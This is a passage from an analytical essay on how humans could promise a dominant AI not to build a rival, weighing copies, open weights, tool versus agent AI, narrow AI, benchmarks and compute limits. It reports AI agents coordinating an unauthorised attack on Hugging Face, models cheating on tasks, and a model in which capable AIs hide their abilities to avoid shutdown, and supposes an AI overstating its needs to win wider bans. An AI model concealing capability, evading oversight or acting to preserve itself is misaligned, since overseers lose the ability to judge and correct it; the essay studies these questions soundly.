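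The same arithmetic suggests how a promise might limit the acceleration. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at the company because the AI now writes code faster than people can check it. If a tenth of the work must always be done at human speed, the whole can never go more than ten times faster, however good the AI becomes. A promise could therefore require people to do certain steps of AI research themselves. This would limit the acceleration without banning AI research assistants, provided that people did not start approving the work unread.

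### Many weaker copies

A trained model is a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run thousands of copies of it. A line that limits what each system can do may therefore permit many copies that together can do much more.

How much extra copies of a model add depends on the task. Suppose one copy has a 0.5 per cent chance of finding a flaw in some piece of software, and anyone can tell at once whether an attempt has worked. If 700 copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995⁷⁰⁰, or about 97 per cent. The true figure would be lower, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Extra copies may add almost nothing on problems where nobody can recognise a right answer, but much of programming, hacking and AI research involves attempts that can be tested.

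*Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) describes an April 2026 Anthropic study in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem of having a weaker model train a stronger one. Human researchers recovered 23 per cent of the performance gap between the two models in seven days. The nine copies recovered 97 per cent in five days, using about $18,000 of computing. This was a single problem with a clear numerical score, the kind that suits copies best.

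In July 2026 a much larger group formed without permission. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined how AI agents at OpenAI used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a several-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. They seem to have been trying to find out how the test they were taking was scored, rather than seeking power.

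These agents were supposed to be working in isolation, which is what matters for drawing the line. If a promise allowed any number of weak systems on condition that people kept them apart, the dominant AI would depend on every operator's ability to do so. A safer rule would limit how many copies may run on connected machines and treat the whole group as one system when testing what it can do. But such a rule would restrict ordinary work. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August.

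### Improving a finished model

Engineers can make a model more capable after its main training has ended, and even after an inspector has tested it. They can connect it to tools, such as programs that search files or run code. They can also train it further on one kind of task, or let it use more computing time on each answer.

The average gain from extra computing time looks small. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scores 156.1 on it, and GPT-5.4 Pro, a version that uses more computation on each answer, scores 157.7. The index rose by 8.2 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the 1.6-point difference equals about seven weeks of progress. The uncertainty range around each score is more than 10 points wide, so the real difference could be zero or several times larger. One ability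 could also improve much more than the average, and a single ability such as hacking might be all that a rival needs.

A test at the end of training therefore gives only a lower bound on what the model may be able to do later. If improvements could quickly multiply its capability by a factor *g*, the margin must be *g* × 2^(*T*/*D*). For example, with a made-up *g* of 1.5, a three-month response requires a margin of 2.5 instead of 1.7.

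It also matters who can make the improvements. Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers set during training. Anyone can then download the model and modify it in private, and the developer can't recall the copies. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. An October 2026 update in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking and related skills at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make the four-month average nearly eight.

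On any of these figures, the public can download within a year what a few closely watched companies may build today. If the dominant AI agreed to a high line because it could watch those companies, it would soon have to watch everyone who owned enough chips to run the resulting models. The promise would need either a separate, lower line for published models or a ban on publishing the strongest ones. The lag depends on what companies currently choose to publish, so it could lengthen without any promise if they stopped publishing.

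### What people have learned

A country can surrender its uranium and dismantle its centrifuges, but its technicians will still know how to run centrifuges. American officials told the Congressional Research Service that if Iran returned to the 2015 limits, its breakout time would lengthen but stay below a year. Iran had learned to operate better centrifuges since 2015, so the same limits would delay it less than before.

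Even if humans let the dominant AI melt down their chips and delete their models, thousands of AI engineers would still remember which training methods work and which expensive mistakes to avoid. That knowledge can be very valuable to a competitor. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave commercial secrecy as one reason the company removed material from METR's report. ETV Bharat reports that he also said describing what drives the acceleration "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

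Skills fade when nobody practises them, which could help a dominant AI over the very long periods that might matter to it. Over a few decades it would help very little, because people write things down and teach one another. Permitted uses of existing models might therefore threaten the AI less than permitted research into better training methods. A hospital can run a diagnostic model for ten years without bringing anyone closer to a rival, but a laboratory that spends ten years finding cheaper ways to train models does bring a rival closer, even if every model it trains is tiny. No later agreement can undo what the laboratory has found.

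### Where the precursors end

If the promise covers precursors, it is hard to see where it should stop. Chips are precursors, and so are the factories that make them, the power stations that supply the factories, and the universities that train the engineers. If the dominant AI could forbid all of these, the promise would be as ruinous as a promise to give up computers.

Of the things that could contribute to a rival, the rule forbids only those that would bring breakout time below the AI's response time. In 1990 the world had many millions of computers and plenty of trained engineers, but nobody could have built anything like a rival within a year. Precursors become dangerous in combination, so restricting one or two that take a long time to replace can be enough. The Iran agreement restricted centrifuges and enriched uranium, but Iran kept its physicists and its nuclear power station. If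 humans could not build a rival without very large numbers of advanced chips, a limit on those chips might similarly leave universities and ordinary computers unrestricted.

This answer works only while something needed to build a rival stays scarce. If better methods ever let a small group train a rival on ordinary computers in a few weeks, no limit on special chips would keep breakout time above the response time, and the rule would then cover ordinary computers too.

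The two sides would have to agree on how long a breakout would take. American estimates of the time Iran would need to turn enriched uranium into a bomb have ranged from "several months" to about a year, even though several countries have already mastered that technology. Nobody has built a rival to a dominant AI, so estimates of how long that would take could easily differ by a factor of ten.

The response time is just as open to dispute, and only the AI knows it. An AI that wanted a wide ban could claim to need a year when it needed a week. With the four-month doubling time, that claim would lower the limit on what humans may build from 96 per cent of a rival's level to 12.5 per cent. Humans could reply that the AI is partly responsible for shortening a long response time. Before giving up more of their technology, they could ask it to notice and stop breaches faster, and offer the inspections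 that would make this possible.

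## Whether narrow AI and tool AI can be marked off from a rival

A safety margin depends on how close a permitted system is to a rival and how fast people could close the gap, and the two sides could argue about both indefinitely. They might avoid this argument by drawing the line by kind of AI instead of by level of capability. A chess program that becomes twice as good, for example, still only plays chess. If some kinds of AI could never threaten the dominant AI however good they became, humans could improve them for centuries without anyone having to recalculate the margin.

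The usual names for this harmless kind are "narrow AI" and "tool AI". A system's range, independence and ability can vary separately, though writers often use the two terms interchangeably and assume that such systems are also weak.

### Three contrasts

A system is *narrow* or *general* depending on how many kinds of task it can do, and *weak* or *strong* depending on how well it does them. It is a *tool* if it gives its answers to a person, and an *agent* if it acts on them itself, often over many steps.

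AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is strong and narrow because it outperforms any person at that problem and can do almost nothing else. GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, is general but weak by the standard in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), which requires a strong system to match human experts. Both are tools. A bot that bids in auctions without asking its owner is an agent, though a narrow and usually weak one.

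The phrase "weak AI" needs particular care in a written promise because it has several meanings. John Searle introduced it to the philosophy of mind in 1980 for the view that computers are useful for studying the mind. He used "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. That dispute is about understanding, and a system could overthrow a dominant AI whichever view was right. Aguirre, a physicist, lists "weak AI" as another name for narrow AI, but he also calls a system weak if it performs below expert level, so AlphaFold is weak in the first sense because it is narrow, but strong in the second because of how well it performs.

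### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for tool AI in his 2012 essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He criticised the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for neglecting it. *Tools versus agents* quotes his account, in which both tools and agents first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, whereas a tool summarises the calculation for its user, including the likely results and the alternatives.

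*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces Karnofsky's example of a tool AI, Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect such a program to trick anyone. He also observed that programmers can separate calculating from acting in nearly all software, and concluded that they could build even a very general AI as a tool.

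Eliezer Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that the summarising step hides most of the difficulty. Suppose a tool recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. Its users can't check how the protein will fold, so they have to trust the plan. If they instead require explanations that people find convincing, the program will select explanations for their effect on people. Yudkowsky borrows a reader's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that he will soon die of it whatever he does, and he kills himself, which ends the disease at no cost.

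Yudkowsky adds that finding good plans takes more than scoring a list of options. Computer scientists took about thirty years to get a program that solves any Rubik's Cube in at most twenty moves. A planner that could improve on such results would have to do original research and write its own code, so a powerful tool would contain much of the machinery of a powerful agent. He doesn't claim that human approval is worthless, but he admits he has made little progress on saying exactly what it gains.

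The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio proposed a design in 2025 that addresses the worry about manipulation. His "Scientist AI" would consist of a model that generates theories to explain observations and a second part that answers questions by giving probabilities. It would not try to please or imitate people, and would have no goal that depended on what they did with its answers. If engineers could build it, it would be the best reply to Yudkowsky's example, because it would report the patient's chances without regard to how he might react.

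All these arguments concern whether a tool would be safe for the people who use it. The dominant AI has a different worry, because people could help a rival threaten it. The tool's users have their own goals, which might include getting rid of the dominant AI. A Scientist AI that answered every question honestly could tell them how likely a given plan of attack was to succeed. If they asked it about 10,000 plans and chose the one with the highest probability of success, they would have completed the calculating step of Karnofsky's agent, and they could then carry out the plan themselves.

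Some of the features that make tools attractive to humans would therefore worry a dominant AI. Aguirre writes that well-designed tools could help people govern powerful AI and could be a source of national power. A dominant AI might even prefer that humans own a disobedient agent rather than a perfectly obedient tool, if the agent had no interest in challenging it.

Allowing people only tool AI would protect the dominant AI somewhat by slowing them down. People who have to read each recommendation before acting on it would fare badly against an opponent that reacts in seconds. But slowness matters much less while they are preparing an attack. A team could spend a year looking for a flaw in the dominant AI's software and then exploit it in an afternoon.

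### Why tools turn into agents

Even if both sides accepted a line between tools and agents, people would have reasons to cross it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argues that agents will beat tools commercially and intellectually.

His commercial argument begins with the person who approves each action. As the program gets faster, that person becomes the bottleneck, much as human reviewers have at Anthropic. Chess shows what may happen next. In contests between mixed teams of people and computers, the people at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, they were increasingly losing games through their own errors, including misclicks. Their work has since shrunk mostly to preparing the program's openings.

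The gain from removing the person also grows as the AI improves. Suppose a task takes an hour of computation and an hour of human checking. Dropping the check doubles the speed. If a better model does the computation in 36 seconds, dropping the check makes the task about a hundred times faster. If a promise allowed tools to improve without limit, each firm would have more and more to gain by breaking it.

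Branwen also argues that the freedom to act makes a system better at finding answers. An agent can decide which data to collect, which experiment to run next and how long to think about each part of a problem. For instance, a medical trial that checks its results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would need. He adds a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose only to report, which makes it equal to the tool, and it does better wherever acting helps. Branwen acknowledges that the proof assumes the agent has enough experience to learn when acting is useless.

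He also grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the spread of agents. When the line is part of a promise, this is the strongest point in favour of tool AI. Firms are pushed towards agents because their competitors might adopt them first, and a rule that bound every firm would remove that pressure. People already accept slower methods when the stakes are high enough, and here their lives would be at stake. But the rule would have to hold everywhere. Yudkowsky also points out that much ordinary software acts without waiting for human approval. Cars adjust their own fuel mixture, and factory robots move without a worker confirming each step. A literal ban on agents would cover these systems, so the promise would have to prohibit only agents that were also strong or general.

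A more basic difficulty is that whether an AI is a tool or an agent may depend on the software around the model, not on the model itself. A language model produces text. Engineers can turn it into an agent with a *scaffold*, an ordinary program that carries out the instructions in the text and feeds the results back to the model. Karnofsky observed that the calculating step is separate from the acting step, so anyone with the model can replace "display this" with "do this". An inspector who examined every number in the model would learn only that it could be used as either a tool or an agent.

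Branwen noticed another route from tool AI to agent when GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, proved able to imitate agents. Its developers had trained it only to predict text, but the text described people pursuing goals, so predicting it well meant predicting what they would do next.

Greater ability can also turn a tool into an agent without any change in its design. If a task has 20 steps and every step must succeed, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will finish about 12 per cent of such tasks, and its owner will want to supervise it. The completion rate rises to about 54 per cent if the model gets each step right 97 per cent of the time, and to about 82 per cent at 99 per cent. Aguirre thinks the early chatbots stayed tool-like largely because they were not competent enough to be trusted with more.

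The history fits that account. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* revisits Karnofsky's expectation that general AI would by default be a tool. For a few years he looked right, because the most general systems mostly answered questions. Developers have since turned the same kind of model into agents, such as those that now do research and engineering at Anthropic.

A line between tools and agents would thus be permissive, but it would not give the dominant AI adequate coverage or decidability. The AI would have to monitor every use of every capable model to know whether humans were keeping the promise, because people could turn a tool into an agent in the time it takes to write a short program.

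### Prohibiting a combination

Aguirre tries to avoid these problems by drawing the line around a combination of properties. He argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once, as only humans now are. A system that lacks one of the three would face lighter rules. He still calls the systems outside the line "Tool AI", by which he means any AI that people can reliably control, so a narrow agent such as a self-driving car can qualify.

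His essay argues against building the full combination, but its detailed rules would allow it under some conditions. Developers could train a system strong in one property without prior permission. For a system strong in two, they would have to register the training and show before release that the risk of major harm was low. For a system strong in all three, a national authority would have to approve a safety plan before training began. The only outright ban is on systems that exceed a limit on computation, which Aguirre sets at 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for use. The limit would stay in place until an international agreement raised it.

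Aguirre concedes that cures for diseases would arrive later without fully general AI, and he regards this as a real loss, but he thinks people would give up surprisingly little overall. Under the scheme, scientists could keep strong narrow models and general assistants that don't act alone. Engineers could also combine several limited systems into a larger one that people supervise, an idea he traces partly to Eric Drexler. In 2019 Drexler described "comprehensive AI services", in which many specialised services, including some that develop new services, together do what others expected of a single superintelligent agent.

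For the dominant AI, both proposals are weak because they judge each part separately. Aguirre says that only the composite as a whole would be both highly general and highly capable. He relies on human control to keep it safe, but human control is what the dominant AI would have to fear. A single system that is general and strong but not autonomous poses the same problem, because the people who use it supply the autonomy, and the laboratory and its model together have all three properties. The dominant AI would have to ask that no permitted system be both general and strong, whether or not it was autonomous, and that would remove most of what makes the proposal attractive to humans.

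The scheme also makes the properties look easier to separate than they are. Aguirre admits in a note that pushing one of them very far tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. He suggests training models with a deliberately limited ability to plan, or models that avoid questions about what to do. His definition of strong autonomy already covers any system that people can easily make autonomous. This closes the loophole left by scaffolds, but only by counting most capable language models as autonomous.

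Individual cases could also be hard to decide. Aguirre counts MuZero, a DeepMind program that can learn chess, Go or video games, as general. But its developers trained it separately for each game, and a reasonable inspector could call each trained version narrow. The limit on computation is easier to apply, but better methods would weaken it, as they would any such limit. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 a year, and he accepts that at that rate the limit would not be useful for long.

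His optimism about tools is also conditional. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the online version of one of the essay's chapters, he judges them probably manageable at least as long as they stay comparable in power to the leading systems of the time. A line between kinds of AI therefore depends partly on how powerful the systems are.

### Whether narrowness can be built and kept

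The distinction between narrow and general AI looks more promising, because narrowness can be a property of the model itself. Nobody can turn AlphaFold into a military strategist by writing a scaffold for it, since it has learned only about proteins. Engineers who wanted a general system would have to train a new one, and starting from AlphaFold would barely help. Narrow systems could therefore become extremely strong without shortening breakout time much, although the chips used and the lessons learned about training could still shorten it.

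Narrow AI systems may need few chips. According to Aguirre, AlphaFold took about one hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, which he puts at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. AlphaFold would therefore have needed about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single chip performing 10¹⁵ FLOP a second could do in 56 hours. Humans could give up most of their large data centres along with general AI and still train systems like AlphaFold. The dominant AI would gain more from the removal of that hardware than from any rule about how people could use it.

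Some useful skills are hard to isolate in a narrow system. Aguirre notes that a self-driving car needs broad knowledge of the world to drive reliably enough for public roads, even though driving looks like one task. A narrow training goal can also produce a general system. Language models learn to predict the next word, and they became general because doing this well requires many different abilities.

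In *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), Eric Michaud and colleagues trained neural networks on an artificial task in which harder skills were built from simpler ones. Networks trained on the full range of problems learned the hard skills much faster than networks trained only on the hard problems, because the easy problems prepared them for the hard ones. For some narrow skills, broad training was necessary in practice. An artificial task can't show how many real skills require broad training. Driving may require it, but protein folding apparently does not.

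If developers have to train a model broadly, they might narrow it afterwards. Michaud and colleagues tried this by *pruning*, or deleting the parts of a network that a chosen skill does not need. They found that skills often aren't confined to separate parts, so removing one may damage another or leave some of the unwanted skill behind. Pruning could still work better than training a small model to copy a large one. It is a reasonable way to make a smaller, specialized model, but the dominant AI would need stronger evidence that the other abilities were gone.

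Another approach is to keep the unwanted knowledge out of a model from the start. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of several language models and trained them from scratch. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on such text. The filtered models resisted this far longer than models whose makers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training, and the filtering did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities. But the models could still use the dangerous information when somebody included it in a question.

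This is encouraging for a developer who wants to publish a model without handing an amateur the means to make a weapon. It helps the dominant AI less, because the humans it must guard against include states and large laboratories that still have the text that was filtered out. Suppose that text made up 1 per cent of the training data, and the original training took 100 days. One pass through it on the same computers would take about a day, and ten passes about ten days. The true figure could be higher, since a model may learn a subject less efficiently when it comes last. But a dominant AI that needs three months to respond to a breach could not rely on this delay. A filtered model is still a general AI, and its general ability lets it learn the missing subject quickly.

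Developers will also have commercial reasons to build hybrids. Aguirre expects that a company with a fixed computing budget might spend half on a general model and half on making it superb in a few fields. The product would be superhuman at, say, drug design and roughly human-level at everything else. Its maker could honestly sell it as a specialist, but the dominant AI would see a general system and would have to estimate how much more training would make it superb at something else.

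### Narrow systems that could still be dangerous

Even a perfectly narrow system could be a rival, because the dominant AI has weaknesses in particular fields. For example, the AI runs on computers, so a program that only found software flaws, but found ones no other system could, might let humans shut down or take over the machines the AI depends on. If that program raised humans' chance of winning a war by ten percentage points, it would be well above the 5.3-point threshold for a rival in the earlier example, even though it could not hold a conversation and never acted without instructions.

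Narrow systems can be harder for the dominant AI to detect because they take less computation to train. Training a flaw-finder might take much more computation than AlphaFold did, but it wouldn't necessarily need the enormous data centres that make general training easy to notice.

Chip design is dangerous for a different reason. A program that only designs chips can't attack anything, but if its designs doubled the work each chip could do, a promise that limited the number of chips would allow twice as much computation. AI research is the narrow field that most clearly leads to a rival. A system could be better than anyone at finding cheaper ways to train models and still count as narrow on any ordinary definition, because it would be useless at medicine, law and war.

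Aguirre makes such exceptions in his own scheme. He thinks an expert system for virology should face stricter rules even if it is narrow and does not act on its own. His concern is harm to the public, but the same reasoning applies to a promise not to build a rival. The parties would have to permit narrow AI field by field, excluding cyber attack, AI research and probably chip design.

Such a list would meet the four demands better than a line between tools and agents. An inspector could often decide a case from a system's inputs and outputs. For example, a model that takes in protein sequences and returns coordinates is easy to identify. The list would age fairly well, although the parties would have to add to it when a new field became dangerous. Its coverage would depend on whether they had thought of every field that mattered. The dominant AI, which knows its own weaknesses best, might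 not want to name them.

The main loss to humans from this would be general assistants, which many people already use every day. They might ask to keep the general models they have and promise only not to build stronger ones. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb's guess that models no larger than GPT-4 could support 20 or 30 years of strong economic growth if people kept refining them. But refining the models would make them more capable, so a promise that allowed it would have to set a limit on how capable they could become.

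## Measuring which side of the line a system is on

A promise to limit the capability of AI systems that humans build needs a way to measure that capability. The two sides could test the capability of a finished system, but only once it exists. Or they could limit what goes into building it, above all computing power. They can count computing power in advance, but it is only a *proxy*, or stand-in, for capability.

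### What a test score depends on

Developers usually test a model with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of problems with an agreed way of scoring the answers. The promise could set a *capability threshold* by forbidding any system that scores above, say, 80 per cent on a benchmark. An inspector would only have to run the test and read the score, though the score depends on more than the model.

Suppose an inspector gives a model a set of unfamiliar puzzles. It solves 60 per cent of them inside a standard program that treats every company's models alike, and 95 per cent inside a program that its developer designed for it. Under an 80 per cent threshold, the model would be legal with the first program and illegal with the second. The standard program is fairer for comparing companies, but the dominant AI would care about the best score anyone could get, because people who meant to use the model against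 it would choose the software in which the model performed best.

Benchmarks also become less useful once a model solves nearly every problem, because the score can't show how much better the next model is. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model had reached the top of most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability. To judge whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Five gave answers suggesting that it could, but after the company followed up with them, its final count was zero. A dominant AI would have little reason to accept a line based on such a survey, since the people answering would be the ones the line restrained.

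METR's *time horizon* has no fixed ceiling, because it measures tasks by their length. METR records how long skilled people take over a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon, *h*, is the length of task that the model completes half the time. If a task takes a person time *t*, the model's chance of success is roughly

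*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where β describes how steeply success falls off.

The people bound by a threshold in these units would find it easier to understand, because a ban on systems that can do a week's skilled work is easier to picture than a ban on scoring 80 per cent. But a 50 per cent success rate is an arbitrary standard, and the dominant AI might not find it reassuring. Suppose a rule bans horizons above 40 hours, and a model has a horizon of 10 hours and a β of 1. The rule would allow this model, but by the formula it would still complete one in ten of the tasks that take a person 90 hours. If people can recognise a success, 22 independent attempts would give them about a 90 per cent chance of at least one.

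A reading can also depend on how examiners score attempts in which the model cheats. Suppose a model has a horizon of 10 hours if they count those attempts as failures and 240 hours if they count them as successes. Examiners have good reason to count them as failures, since a model that gets round a task has not done the work. But getting round obstacles is also an ability, and it would matter a great deal to a dominant AI that relied on obstacles for protection.

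The higher reading is 24 times the lower one. If horizons double every four months, that is about 18 months of progress. The parties would have to widen the safety margin to cover this uncertainty. For a dominant AI that needs three months to respond to a breach, the earlier calculation gave a margin of 1.7, so humans could build up to 59 per cent of a rival's level. If the test could understate a system by a factor of 24, the margin would have to be about 40, and humans would have to stop at 2.5 per cent. These percentages are only illustrative, but they show that bad measurement would make humans give up systems that were probably harmless.

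### Scoring general intelligence

The parties might instead define artificial general intelligence (AGI) and measure how close each system comes to it. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues proposed a scheme called "Levels of AGI" in 2023. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes the scheme as separating depth from breadth, which largely match the earlier contrasts between weak and strong AI and between narrow and general AI. Somebody would still have to choose the tasks before a system could be tested for either.

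*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as AGI if it matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. Psychologists have spent over a century working out which mental abilities vary together, and the paper uses the resulting theory to divide thinking into ten domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each domain is worth 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57, and both scored zero for storing long-term memories.

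*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the ten domains come from an existing theory, so a developer can't pass a system by choosing tests it happens to be good at. A fixed list also helps a promise, because the developer of a forbidden system couldn't choose tests that the system happens to fail. The same paper notes that the definition doesn't say whether performance in response to prompts is enough, which leaves some cases undecided.

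The equal weights cause more trouble. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could earn nine points for speed while being unable to retain anything it learned, and he doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. The dominant AI would have the opposite worry, that a dangerous system might score too low. A system with full marks in knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, and none in anything else, would score only 40. It could not process images or sound or retain what it learned, but it might still be very good at finding flaws in software. GPT-5 already scored 36 out of 40 in those four areas.

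The scale also stops too early. A system far better than any living mathematician gets the same 10 points for mathematics as one that has mastered only the standard material. Hendrycks and colleagues say they set out to measure human-level ability and exclude specialised know-how of economic value. A scale for rivals would have to begin roughly where theirs ends, with weights that reflect where the dominant AI is vulnerable.

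### The incentive to hide capability

All these tests rely on a system showing what it can do. Mohseni gives a reason to doubt that it will if a good result leads to a shutdown.

In his model, humans would halt a highly capable AI if they knew how capable it was. Let *V* be what the AI gains by being allowed to continue, and let *c* be what it loses by hiding its ability. The examiners notice the concealment with probability η. A capable AI does better by hiding if

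*c* < (1−η)*V*.

If continuing is worth 100 to the AI and hiding its ability subtracts 20, it gains by hiding unless the examiners would notice more than 80 per cent of the time. Highly capable AIs also have to be fairly rare. If they were common, humans would halt the AIs that seemed weak as well, and seeming weak would gain an AI nothing. Under these conditions, every highly capable AI in the model hides its ability, so a low score no longer distinguishes a weak system from a strong one.

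An AI with harmless goals has the same incentive to conceal as a hostile one, because it can't pursue its goals after it has been halted. Mohseni concludes that concealment is not evidence of hostility, and he advises against basing the decision to halt an AI on capability alone.

A capability threshold in the promise would be a rule of the kind he warns against. His result covers only an AI that values continuing, which might exclude a simple tool, but the tool's builders would have a similar incentive. A laboratory that had spent a billion dollars on training would lose that money if an inspector found the model slightly too capable, so it might not try hard to get a higher score.

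### Counting what goes in

A finished model cannot change how much computation was used to train it, so a limit on training computation avoids Mohseni's problem, although the model's makers could still lie about the total. Such a limit can also be checked before anyone has built anything dangerous. Peter Barnett and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would prefer to limit capability itself. But their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), explains that nobody can confidently predict before training what a new AI will be able to do.

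*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that computing power has properties no other input to AI shares, most obviously that it requires physical machinery. Anyone can copy data and training methods onto a disk, but chips take up space, use electricity and come from very few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need and that only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits.

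The MIRI draft, one example of a written limit on computation, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the developer used only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The draft would also prohibit further training above 10²³ FLOP for models that existed before the agreement.

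A limit on hardware supports these rules. Any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. An undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore do small training runs easily but would be very slow to reach the prohibited level.

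The draft defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could safely test. It therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits on computation without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. In a dispute, the parties would have to settle only how much computation somebody had used. Scher and colleagues cite a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and note that such numerical caps prevent disputes over the meaning of words.

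Aguirre's limits, described earlier, are much higher. His training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is a thousand times MIRI's, and a system running at his other limit, 10²⁰ FLOP per second, would perform 10²⁷ operations in 116 days. MIRI's limit would have forbidden several models that were already public in 2025, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and too high a limit could be disastrous. A dominant AI would probably reason the same way. Humans could fairly ask what evidence supported a limit that required them to give up so much.

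### Whether computation predicts danger

The computer scientist Sara Hooker thinks the evidence is thin. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she examines two rules that applied extra scrutiny to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The European Union's AI Act set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, set it at 10²⁶. She says that neither document justifies its number, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale.

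She also argues that the link between size and performance keeps shifting. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same job with two cores and four graphics chips. More recently, a language model called Aya 23 easily outperformed BLOOM with only 4.5 per cent as many adjustable numbers, because it had better data and training methods. Hooker adds that neither rule specifies precisely how to count an operation, so a developer could choose whichever method gave the lowest total. The MIRI draft partly addresses this by requiring developers to count in two ways and report the higher figure.

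Defenders of compute limits reply that critics expect too much of them. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* describes a two-stage system in which regulators use computation to choose which models to test, then restrict only those that test badly. It argues that the most capable language models have consistently been among those with the most training, and that without a first filter every start-up would have to pay for expensive tests. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) likewise calls it misguided to ask whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds, because regulators can use both. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), some researchers want treaties to combine several measures because computation is a limited proxy for risk, since its link to capability is an observed pattern, not a scientific law.

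The two-stage system works well for ordinary regulation, where a filter is useful even if it misses some risky models. It works less well for the promise, because a model below the filter's threshold would never be tested, and the dominant AI could lose its position to a single missed rival. The threshold would have to be low enough to catch every possible rival, including unusually efficient ones, and would then also catch many harmless systems.

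Hooker's remedy suits the promise even less. She recommends a threshold that adjusts each year to pick out a fixed top percentage of new models, which keeps a regulator's workload steady as the industry grows. But if every laboratory's models became ten times as capable, the same percentage would still fall below the threshold, even though all of them would be closer to being a rival. She also suggests an index that combines several measures of performance, which would bring back the difficulties of testing.

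A fixed limit becomes more burdensome over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that, without restrictions, developers will have trained 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that the number will rise faster each year. For a regulator, this growth means more paperwork, but under a promise with a limit ten times lower, humans would have to give up those 165 models and many smaller ones.

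Training is also only part of the computation that matters, since a finished model can do more when it uses more computing time. Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, explains why regulators can't just add the computation used to run a model to the computation used to train it. The total would depend on how people used the model, so the same model could be legal for one user and illegal for another. Aguirre's separate limit on operations per second would handle this better, because an inspector can apply it to a building full of chips without checking what each chip is running.

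### How a fixed limit wears away

Even if the parties started with the right limit on training computation, better training methods would make it too high. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years a system trained with computation *C* will be as capable as one trained with *C* × *r*^*t* at the start. To keep the permitted capability constant, the parties would have to lower the limit from *C* to *C*/*r*^*t*.

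The table applies this to a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Its last column assumes a home graphics card that performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 3 × 10²¹ in a year.

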